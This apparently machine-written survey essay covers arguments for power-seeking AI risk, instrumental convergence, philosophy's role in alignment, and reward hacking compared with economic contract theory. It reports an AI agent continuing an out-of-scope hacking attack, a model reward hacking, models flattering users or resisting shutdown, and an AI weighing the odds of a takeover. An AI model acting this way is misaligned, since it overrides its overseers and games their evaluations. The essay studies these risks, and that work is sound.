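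*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises about what will happen by 2070. In the paper, "agentic" systems are those that make and carry out plans.

| Premise | Objection | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build powerful, agentic AI at a feasible cost | Machines can't become capable enough | Tests of AI agents on long, real projects |
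| 2. They will have strong incentives to build it | Tools without desires could do the same work | Comparing agents with simpler tools on the same jobs |
| 3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Language models already understand human morality quite well | Tests of whether they act on that understanding |
| 4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | An agent may find power useful and still not pay the price of getting it | Measuring what harm models will do to gain resources or avoid shutdown |
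| 5. The problem will grow until all of humanity is disempowered | "Disempowerment" has several meanings, some fairly mild | Models of how rival AI systems, companies and governments would respond |
| 6. This would be an existential catastrophe | A future without humans might be no worse | Moral argument, since no experiment could decide it |

In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the six premises a 60% chance would give the whole argument about a 5% chance (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Carlsmith's own rough estimates in April 2021 also came to about 5%. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the overall probability, so one good objection can change the result substantially. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapted the premises to organize evidence.

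Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith objected to the first premise in 2022, arguing that machines will never rule the world, but AI agents have improved so much since then that the premise is now easier to believe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a smart machine would need desires at all, when most technology works without them, but then grants that it will have some. On the fifth premise, Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment and argues that many versions could fall well short of catastrophe. People disagree about the sixth premise because their values differ. A fact about AI won't change the mind of someone who thinks that wiser and more numerous beings might replace us and that this would be fine.

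Most of the recent dispute is about the fourth premise. Its usual defense is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, information and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. Nick Bostrom inferred in 2012 that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this combines claims that need separate support:

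- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it is much harder to establish than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

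Gallow also tested the idea mathematically, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Gallow found that Sia would be somewhat biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later, but found no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay her.

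The model's weak point is its assumption that Sia's liking for one possible world is no guide to her liking for similar ones. Real goals have more structure. An AI that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with two thousand even more, which makes extra steel and electricity useful to it. Gallow's results therefore undermine the claim that any random mind would want resources, but they offer less reassurance about the kinds of minds that companies train.

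Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it "promotes" one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of two existing accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports this claim. The objection is limited, because an engineer could ask what the system will do without using the word "reason".

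### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favor power. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, including a shutdown state it can never leave. They asked what happens if someone shuffles the rewards among the states. In a simplified version, suppose the agent will settle permanently in one of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. Shutdown will have the best reward in only 1% of the shuffles, so in that sense "most" goals favor avoiding it. They conjectured that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

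Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and 99 lie outside it, about 90% of shuffles put the best reward in Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents should go there. If that's right, developers have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it's wrong, because a sensible agent would treat 900 ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of states was also a poor guide to behavior in the original argument.

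Thorstad adds that there are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her, because upbringing matters more than the number of options. This is a good objection to counting options, but training could still produce a system that avoids shutdown. For example, a system rewarded for finishing tasks might learn that it can't finish them when it's switched off.

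In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the first. Survival is usually like this, because a living agent can often do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Free information is similar, since an agent can ignore it.

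Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then it may be unclear which position has more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and get one of the other nine at random, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1 in 4 and leave the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule out the bad one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will raise its chance to 1 in 4, which is better than the 1 in 9 it would get by ruling out another. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how such agents get their goals.

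An agent that could bring about any outcome wouldn't face this trade-off. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-total control than about systems that operate among many rivals.

Whether an AI attempts a takeover also depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose an AI expects to get 60% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by taking over, and nothing if it tries and fails. It will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If its goals are so strange that cooperating would get it only 1% of what it wants, it will try whenever it thinks its chance is above 1%. Tarsney lists the probability of such gambles as an open question, and answering it requires a defensible assumption about which goals training produces.

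Thorstad and Tarsney both think that instrumental convergence alone isn't enough to predict what an AI will do. But Thorstad wants a strong argument before governments act on the risk, while Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". They disagree about how much evidence policymakers should require, which more theorems won't settle.

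### From what models say to what they do

The third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, is easier to test. Thorstad expects some misalignment, but points out that an AI that values green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. The standard examples of worse failures come from very simple systems. One that was supposed to reduce the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Language models understand far more about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

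That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and do something else while working on a task. Großmann quotes an AI agent from a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued anyway, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Breaking into a computer system is much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without wanting to destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live there. Researchers could give models tasks where extra money or permissions would help, vary how much harm the models would have to cause to get them, and measure how much each model accepts. If stronger models accepted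 less harm, even when they didn't suspect a test, that would support Thorstad's view.

Work can count as safety research whether it argues for or against the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for academics, the Global Priorities Institute asks for careful models of how AI could cause a catastrophe and says it is "just as interested" in careful cases against the risk.

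### Wei Dai's list

Even an AI that never seeks power will need some standard for its behavior. Dale and Saad warn in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences, the obvious choice, "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They add that it isn't obvious what to use instead.

In August 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, published a list called *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. Dai suspected that philosophers were staying away partly because they didn't know what there was to do. The list has nine headings:

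- decision theory, for AI systems and their designers
- ethics in an infinite or astronomically large universe
- the fair distribution of AI's benefits
- "metaphilosophical paternalism", or whether people can be trusted to use their own philosophical judgment in spending those benefits
- metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct
- forecasting how AI will affect philosophical progress
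- combining the preferences of several users or several AI systems
- normativity, the nature of reasons and requirements
- "metaethical policing"

One entry under preferences is the question of how two AI systems that want to merge should combine their goals. A reader asked why they wouldn't do it however they liked. Dai answered that somebody has to program them to use some particular method, and that some safety schemes have an AI ask its user about important decisions, so the user would need an answer too.

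Metaethical policing means looking for hidden assumptions about the nature of morality in proposals for aligning AI. Suppose a developer plans to let an AI reflect until it works out what is right. This might go well if there are moral facts that any intelligent mind can discover. But if morality depends on human attitudes, a mind unlike ours could reflect for a very long time and reach conclusions we would find horrible. Dai wanted philosophers to point out such assumptions and encourage designs that would turn out well whichever theory is true.

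Dai first posted the list during an online question session with the philosopher William MacAskill, and was told that quite a few of the topics were already more or less mainstream philosophy. That is true of decision theory, infinite ethics and normativity, among others. Dai agreed, but wanted philosophers to study them differently. Decision theorists often ask which theory best fits our intuitions about how people should choose. For AI, Dai thought it more useful to ask what would happen if a system followed each theory, and which result we would prefer.

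Another commenter had almost entirely different priorities, and put the analysis of agency and goal-directed behavior first. The commenter also wanted philosophers to set out the arguments for danger rigorously, and to examine whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces, as the debate method for training honest AI assumes. Dai doubted that much work remained on agency, since economists already usefully define a rational agent by its utility function. The commenter didn't find such definitions very helpful. Later work on power-seeking somewhat supports the commenter, because Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney all had to decide what kind of agent they were discussing before they could prove or criticize anything.

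Six years later, in 2025, Dai wrote that a few philosophers had called the list helpful but that he knew of no concrete follow-up. He compared alignment teams without professional philosophers to a particle collider project with engineers but no physicists. A philosopher who had moved to AI safety full-time replied that each question would require reading at least ten papers and probably writing a book, and that other philosophers still wouldn't agree with the answer. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few other philosophers.

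Another philosopher in the discussion estimated that maybe 50 philosophers engaged with AI safety or the related effective altruism movement. This philosopher thought AI researchers had little interest in such work and probably wouldn't use it unless the author worked hard to persuade them. Dai later suggested that philosophers begin with the much more achievable goal of making these problems easier for AI researchers, decision makers and the public to understand.

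### How much philosophy alignment needs

Dai thought the difficulty of these questions was a reason to slow AI development. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says he thinks many of them can wait. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

Carlsmith's essay treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" means from ordinary examples and then have to decide whether it covers a misleading silence. AI systems will face many more such decisions, some unlike anything people have dealt with. He wants them to decide in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. A very advanced AI will probably know how to do this, so the harder task is getting it to reason that way when it acts.

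Carlsmith doesn't think developers need to solve ethics, consciousness or decision theory first, or even know how people will eventually solve them. They would need much more philosophy to build an AI to rule the universe, but Carlsmith recommends building systems that follow instructions instead. An AI's concepts also don't have to hold up under unlimited optimization. An AI that tries to be as honest as possible may reach bizarre borderline cases, but one that just avoids lying mostly won't. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or secretly copy itself off its developer's computers.

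Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a problem that can't wait. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but it's less clear when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. An AI that could predict our reactions far better than any advertiser would face this question constantly. It couldn't always ask us, because we might not understand the situation, there might not be time, or the way it asked might determine our answer. Carlsmith thinks large-scale manipulation by AI systems could itself be an existential catastrophe.

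This also complicates the plan to leave hard philosophy until AI can help. The philosopher who answered Dai hoped that obedient AI assistants would map out every position, objection and reply. Dai pointed out that such a map grows exponentially, so somebody has to decide which parts to explore. He added that people who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions. An assistant that chose which arguments to show us would have a lot of influence over our conclusions, so the plan works only if developers solve enough of the manipulation problem first.

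Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people applying principles to new cases, training models on them, and studying what models do when they reflect on their own values. The results are hard to grade. Forecasters can test their methods on short-term predictions, but philosophers never get that kind of feedback. They can find out what people agree on, but people may agree on something false.

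### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

The most organized attempt to bring philosophers into the field was probably a fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety. It taught philosophers about the current state of AI safety and asked them to clarify the field's concepts. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen papers, received $50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers, and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*.

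Gallow's paper on Sia came out of this program, and Sharadin wrote most of the paper on promotion during it. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that building agents out of language models reduces the risk of catastrophe. Elliott Thornley challenged the popular idea that any sufficiently rational agent must act as if it had a utility function, and proved theorems about how difficult it is to make an AI that lets people switch it off. Jacqueline Harding worked on what it means for part of a language model to represent something. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, which defines the field broadly.

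The fellows evidently felt free to disagree with their sponsor, the Center for AI Safety. Several of these papers weaken the case for existential risk, although the center organized a well-known 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The fellows were also a small group who read each other's drafts. Gallow and Sharadin thank many of the same people, so their similar conclusions are less independent than they appear.

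### Is alignment the wrong target?

Großmann's November 2026 paper argues that the whole effort to align AI is misguided because alignment isn't well defined, can't be solved where it is defined, and wouldn't be enough if it were solved.

On definition, Großmann points out that human values conflict and change over time, and that AI can change them. People who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to let AI act on its own, and then judge its behavior by the new standard. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI to follow "human values" in general, but less so for a developer who says in advance that a model must not access certain files. Großmann accepts that such narrow targets can be well defined, so the objection is that no single target covers everything people want.

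The argument that alignment is unsolvable relies partly on proofs that no procedure can check every possible program for certain kinds of harmful behavior. The same limits apply to ordinary software, but engineers still prove that particular programs are correct, often by writing them in a form that is easy to check. Nobody writes a neural network that way, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove a large model safe. This doubt is based on current methods rather than on the theorems. Großmann acknowledges that the theorems describe worst cases and that restricted versions of the problem may be solvable.

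A better argument is that even very rare failures add up, as in Critch's example of an operation repeated a million times.

Großmann is most convincing on why alignment isn't enough. Software that predicts crime may send police to an area, where they record more crime, which leads the software to send more police. This can happen even when every record is accurate. Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than their members. In one study Großmann cites, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Critch reached much the same conclusion in 2020, but without this evidence.

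Alignment research can still be worthwhile, just as brakes are worth having even though they don't prevent every car accident. Großmann ends with a milder claim than the opening one, calling for more spending on resilient institutions without waiting for alignment to be solved. To decide how much money to move, a funder would have to compare what each kind of work achieves, and impossibility proofs can't provide that comparison.

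### When is a philosophical problem solved?

Philosophers settle some questions. Tarsney's proof rules out a complete measure of power that predicts the choices of an agent with unknown goals. The Dreamland example shows that counting states isn't enough to predict what an AI will do. Philosophers make other questions, such as how much harm a model will do to avoid being switched off, precise enough for somebody else to answer.

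Other questions have remained open for a very long time. One commenter on Dai's list called some of its entries, including metaphilosophy and normativity, "completed", because no argument could be rigorous enough to show that one ethical theory is correct. Many philosophers would dispute that, so it is a weak reason to regard the subject as closed. In population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unappealing implication. Philosophers who know all the proofs can still choose different answers, because they disagree about which implication is worst.

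Lasting disagreement doesn't by itself disqualify a research problem. A more serious flaw is that nobody could recognize an answer, as with "What is the nature of normativity?" A much better open problem is "Does this alignment proposal still work if there are no moral facts?", because people who disagree about whether moral facts exist can still agree on the answer.

Developers can't always wait for philosophers to agree. An AI that talks to millions of people will treat some emotional appeals as acceptable and others as manipulative, whether or not anyone has a good theory of the difference. Philosophers who disagree about why manipulation is wrong may still agree about most cases, and a developer could start with those. The AI should be most cautious in the disputed cases, which are also where it would be most useful to know which considerations the disagreement depends on.

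## A badly specified objective as three disciplines see it

All three disciplines have studied what happens when someone rewards an AI system according to a measure that leaves out something people care about. Computer scientists call the result reward hacking. Economists know the same problem from bonus schemes, and philosophers ask what the measure should have contained. If this is one problem, a solution from one discipline should help the other two.

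In a small example, an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks, x units for the first and y for the second. In writing software, for instance, x could be effort spent on passing the tests and y effort spent on keeping the program easy to maintain. People value the result at √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on a task adds less value than the one before. The agent chooses the division that earns it the most reward.

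| Reward | x | y | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| √x + √y | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

With half the proper weight on y, the agent shifts effort until one more unit would earn the same on either task, at which point x is four times y. In this example, including y at all matters much more than weighting it correctly. Leaving it out loses people 29% of the possible value, while giving it half its proper weight loses only 5%.

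Repairing the reward requires work from all three disciplines. Roughly speaking, computer scientists look for missing terms such as y, economists design the weights, and philosophers ask which terms belong in the sum at all.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which is what people want, with a proxy, which is what the system is trained on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

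J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse. In the software example, going from an even split to all x does this. Going from an even split to 8 and 2 does it under the half-weight reward, so that reward is hackable too, although people lose little from the switch.

Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its score while lowering the owner's. If it earns points only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two.

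Even the harmless omission becomes a problem once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, which averages half a point under both the two-room reward and the owner's true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing under the two-room reward but is worth a full point to the owner, so the two-room reward favors the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Rewarding only a narrow task therefore can't guarantee safety, because the narrow reward will always be hackable with respect to people's wider values.

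But "hackable" means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It even considers policies that score badly on the proxy but would do great good, although they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

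*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving test, which compares the system with a base policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that base policy. It is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. To apply only the second condition, suppose the software agent's base policy puts 9 units on x and 1 on y, which is worth 4. The half-weight reward then passes and the x-only reward fails. If the base policy divides effort evenly, both fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards meet this standard. However, a system can pass by improving only slightly on a poor base policy.

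Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others, who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some experiments the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, so a designer who checked early would have trusted the proxy, but then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept climbing. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. By 2026 it was common, and METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing it. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found hacking in methods that use a reward to steer a finished language model as it writes, and reduced it by capping the reward.

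### Bonuses for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, and that the best contract may be a fixed salary even when some of the work can be measured well.

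In their model, workers can move effort freely between tasks, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. Workers will also do a certain amount without any bonus, and up to that point they don't mind how they divide it. An employer who pays a fixed wage can therefore just ask for the right division. Their example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care and courtesy, and a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality moves all of the contractor's effort away from care, so the best bonus is zero. (Carroll's theorem on linear contracts deals with a different kind of ignorance, about what the agent is able to do.)

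In the software example, a human programmer on a salary who is content to work 10 hours and divide them evenly produces a value of 4.47. With a bonus for passing tests, the programmer spends every hour on the tests and would have to work 20 hours to produce the same value, since √20 is also 4.47.

Some evidence suggests that companies pay people this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay. Their explanation is that an employed manager with a sales bonus would neglect the long-run value of a restaurant someone else owns.

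The model also implies remedies other than pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict what workers may do besides their main job. These remedies may transfer to AI better than salaries do. A developer could train one AI model hard on passing tests and have a different, less heavily optimized one review the code for maintainability, or withhold tools that the task doesn't need.

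### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) brought this economics to AI researchers. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. All real contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. A reward function has gaps for much the same reasons. Designers overlook things, save effort, or want something that no known training method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to ask which imperfect reward works best, as economists do with contracts.

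For example, it's easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. The multitask argument implies that the designer may do better to reward speed less than would otherwise be ideal, so that this reward doesn't overwhelm the weak signal for cooperation.

Another suggestion comes from the economics of ownership. When a contract can't cover every decision, it can help to sell the firm to the person whose decisions matter most, who then lives with all the consequences. For an AI that labels photographs on a social network, "selling the firm" would mean also rewarding it for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that Google probably suffered on measures like these when its software labeled Black people as gorillas. But this approach aligns the system with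 the company, so the reward would still leave out harms that customers never notice or don't mind.

Their main point is that law and custom fill the gaps in a contract. Suppose you pay someone for each box they carry across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. They will walk around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases. A carrier who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. The robot in the 2016 list of safety problems had no such norms to guide it. Designers can't just write the norms in, because norms vary too much. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an aligned AI will need some way to consult the norms around it, as people do.

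### What belongs in the sum

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, which is how to get a system to act reliably on given values, and a normative part, which is what those values should be. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can finish the technical part and load in the values later, because the technical methods may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning maximizes a running total of reward, which fits theories that add up good and bad, such as utilitarianism, better than theories in which people have rights that no total can override.

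Suppose y is work on protecting users' private data, and users have a right to at least 4 units of it. With 10 units of effort, a weight of about 0.82 on √y gives exactly that. If the budget drops to 5 units, the same weight gives only 2, while the right still requires 4. No fixed weight can replace a right, so an engineer who has committed to a weighted sum has already made a moral choice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that separating the technical from the normative is convenient for a research paper but hides how they interact.

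A system might try to learn the right weights by watching people. Gabriel lists six things it could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behavior reveals, the preferences people would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Revealed preferences are the easiest to collect, but people want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People also learn to want less when they have had little. If users have grown used to programs that break, their purchases will show that they hardly value maintenance. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, which doesn't require discovering the true morality first.

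Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences would be the wrong target even if researchers could measure them perfectly. (This is the computer scientist Micah Carroll, not the economist.) People build their preferences out of reasons and values, and may have no rate of exchange between, say, a friendship and a career. A formula like √x + √y assumes such a rate. They would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a record of choices can't show whether someone put work before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They want "thick" models of value, which represent both a choice and the reasons behind it.

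These objections apply to a lot of current work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% do not define values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximization. These percentages are probably too high for alignment research as a whole, because the sample came from papers citing four well-known works on training with human feedback.

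But replacing preferences with role standards doesn't get rid of the original problem. Training a system to be a good assistant requires someone or something to judge whether each answer met the standard, and those judgments become a new measure that can leave things out.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

In March 2026, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the 1991 multitask model directly to AI systems. They make five assumptions:

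- The quality of an AI's work has more than one dimension.
- Evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The AI's behavior responds to how people evaluate it.
- The AI has limited resources.
- Tools that work together create new dimensions of quality, such as whether the output of one suits the next.

In the model, the AI acts partly on the reward and partly on what people really want. If w is the weight people put on some quality and r is its weight in the reward, the AI acts as though the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the influence of the evaluation. For a quality that nobody evaluates, r is zero. Wang and Huang prove that the AI will put too little effort into such qualities, whatever method trained it. With λ at one half and a reward of √x, the software agent acts on a weight of 1 for x and 0.5 for y, so it chooses x = 8 and y = 2, as it would if the designer had given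 y half its weight.

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that developers can't fix like a bug, but their proof doesn't quite support that. They assume that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. A single score of √x + √y meets this assumption when quality has two dimensions, x and y, yet an agent trained on it divides its effort perfectly. The theorem also requires that some qualities earn no reward at all. This is a realistic assumption, since evaluators do overlook things, but once it is made, the result is only that the agent neglects the unrewarded qualities. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already derived this, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

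Their new contribution is a set of predictions based on a distortion index for each quality, which is the weight the AI acts on divided by the weight people give that quality. An employer can rarely calculate such an index for a human worker, but a developer can compute how a reward model's score responds to each quality before releasing the system. For instance, if human raters reward agreeable answers more than they should, the index predicts that the AI will flatter users.

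Wang and Huang predict that the AI will neglect even an evaluated quality if its weight in the reward is lower than its true weight, but this conflicts with the main theorem. Suppose the reward is 0.5√x and λ is again one half. The agent acts on weights of 0.75 for x and 0.5 for y, so it puts 6.9 units on x, well above the ideal 5. The index for x is 0.75, from which they would predict too little effort on x. A developer has to compare the indices with each other, because an index below 1 doesn't by itself show that a quality will get too little effort. The developer also has to get the true weights from users or experts, which raises Gabriel's normative question again.

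Wang and Huang go further beyond the older theory in predicting that the same model will do worse on unchecked qualities as it gets more tools. Suppose every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality worth checking, and developers can run five checks per tool. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so developers can check 50 of 55 qualities. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, so they can check only 500 of 5,050. This falling share doesn't by itself prove that hacking gets worse, since most pairs may hardly matter. Researchers could test Wang and Huang's prediction fairly easily, though they report no experiments themselves. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI will gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it well, but they don't have a full proof.

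### How training differs from hiring

As Siegmann noted, training can change what the agent wants, unlike a wage. This undermines the multitask theory's most surprising advice, to pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works because people do some of the job without a bonus, but an AI that learns only from reward learns nothing if it gets the same reward whatever it does.

Language models are an intermediate case, because they learn many behaviors from text before any training with rewards. During that later training, developers often penalize a model for moving too far from those behaviors. This penalty is perhaps the closest equivalent in AI to the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, and it helps only to the extent that the original behaviors were good.

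An AI also needn't value payment. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate their proposal with a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. It's unclear what the equivalent of the $100 would be for an AI agent working under another AI agent. A bonus would influence only a system that already wanted high scores. The 2026 study of reward-seeking suggests that some training pushes AI systems toward wanting them. The economists' model may therefore fit reward-seeking systems best, and these are the systems developers least want to have.

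Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI comes without interests of its own, so in principle it shares its designer's goal. They argue that the AI and its designer are nonetheless in conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. This assumes that the system pursues the stated reward, but it may have learned to pursue something else that merely earned reward during training. Unlike an employee, who can read the contract, a trained system learns only from the consequences of what it tried. This creates a second gap, between the reward and what the system learned, for which contract theory has no obvious counterpart.

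The missing courts and norms are a smaller problem than they were in 2018, at least as far as knowledge goes, because a language model's training text covers many norms and the model can usually state that one shouldn't break a vase. But it lacks the carrier's incentives, since nobody can sue it or dock its pay. A temp hired to test web pages would probably have left the Philadelphia police form alone, from fear of trouble if not from conscience. Courts can still hold the developer responsible, which would give the company a reason to close the gaps in its model's rewards. The theory of incomplete contracts therefore probably applies better between the public and a company than between a company and its model.

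### New results or new words?

Some of the borrowing consists of translating AI researchers' terms into economists' terms. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI researchers' new terms for scheming, such as "covert subversion", describe things economists had already defined. The translation is useful if the economists' definition comes with a remedy, but the remedy Rauba and colleagues work through is the miner's bonus.

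Philosophers have borrowed from economists too. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) uses the principal-agent model to argue that the real cause of misalignment is asymmetric information, where one party knows something the other doesn't. That fits a designer who can't measure y, but not one who never thought of y and could watch everything the agent did without seeing anything wrong. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the specific implications of incomplete contracts for language models as "underexplored", seven years after Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about such contracts.

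The clearest new result comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues, who treat reward design as a game in which the designer moves first and the model responds. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers to political questions 90% of the time and neutral answers 10% of the time. A user values a neutral answer at 2 and a left-leaning one at 1. Training rewards the model for its answers but penalizes it for departing from its original behavior. If the designer uses the user's true values as the reward, the model gives neutral answers only 23% of the time. If the designer exaggerates the reward to 3 for neutral answers and 0 for left-leaning ones, the model gives neutral answers 69% of the time, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

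Wang and colleagues proved that when rewards are capped, the best reward gives full marks to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below it. In their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied on average in more than 66% of comparisons with each rival. So even a designer who knew exactly what people wanted, and left nothing out, shouldn't always use that as the reward. The result depends on a penalty specific to AI training, so nobody could have derived it from the 1991 model. It draws more on game theory in general than on contract theory, whose tools Wang and colleagues say they don't explicitly use.

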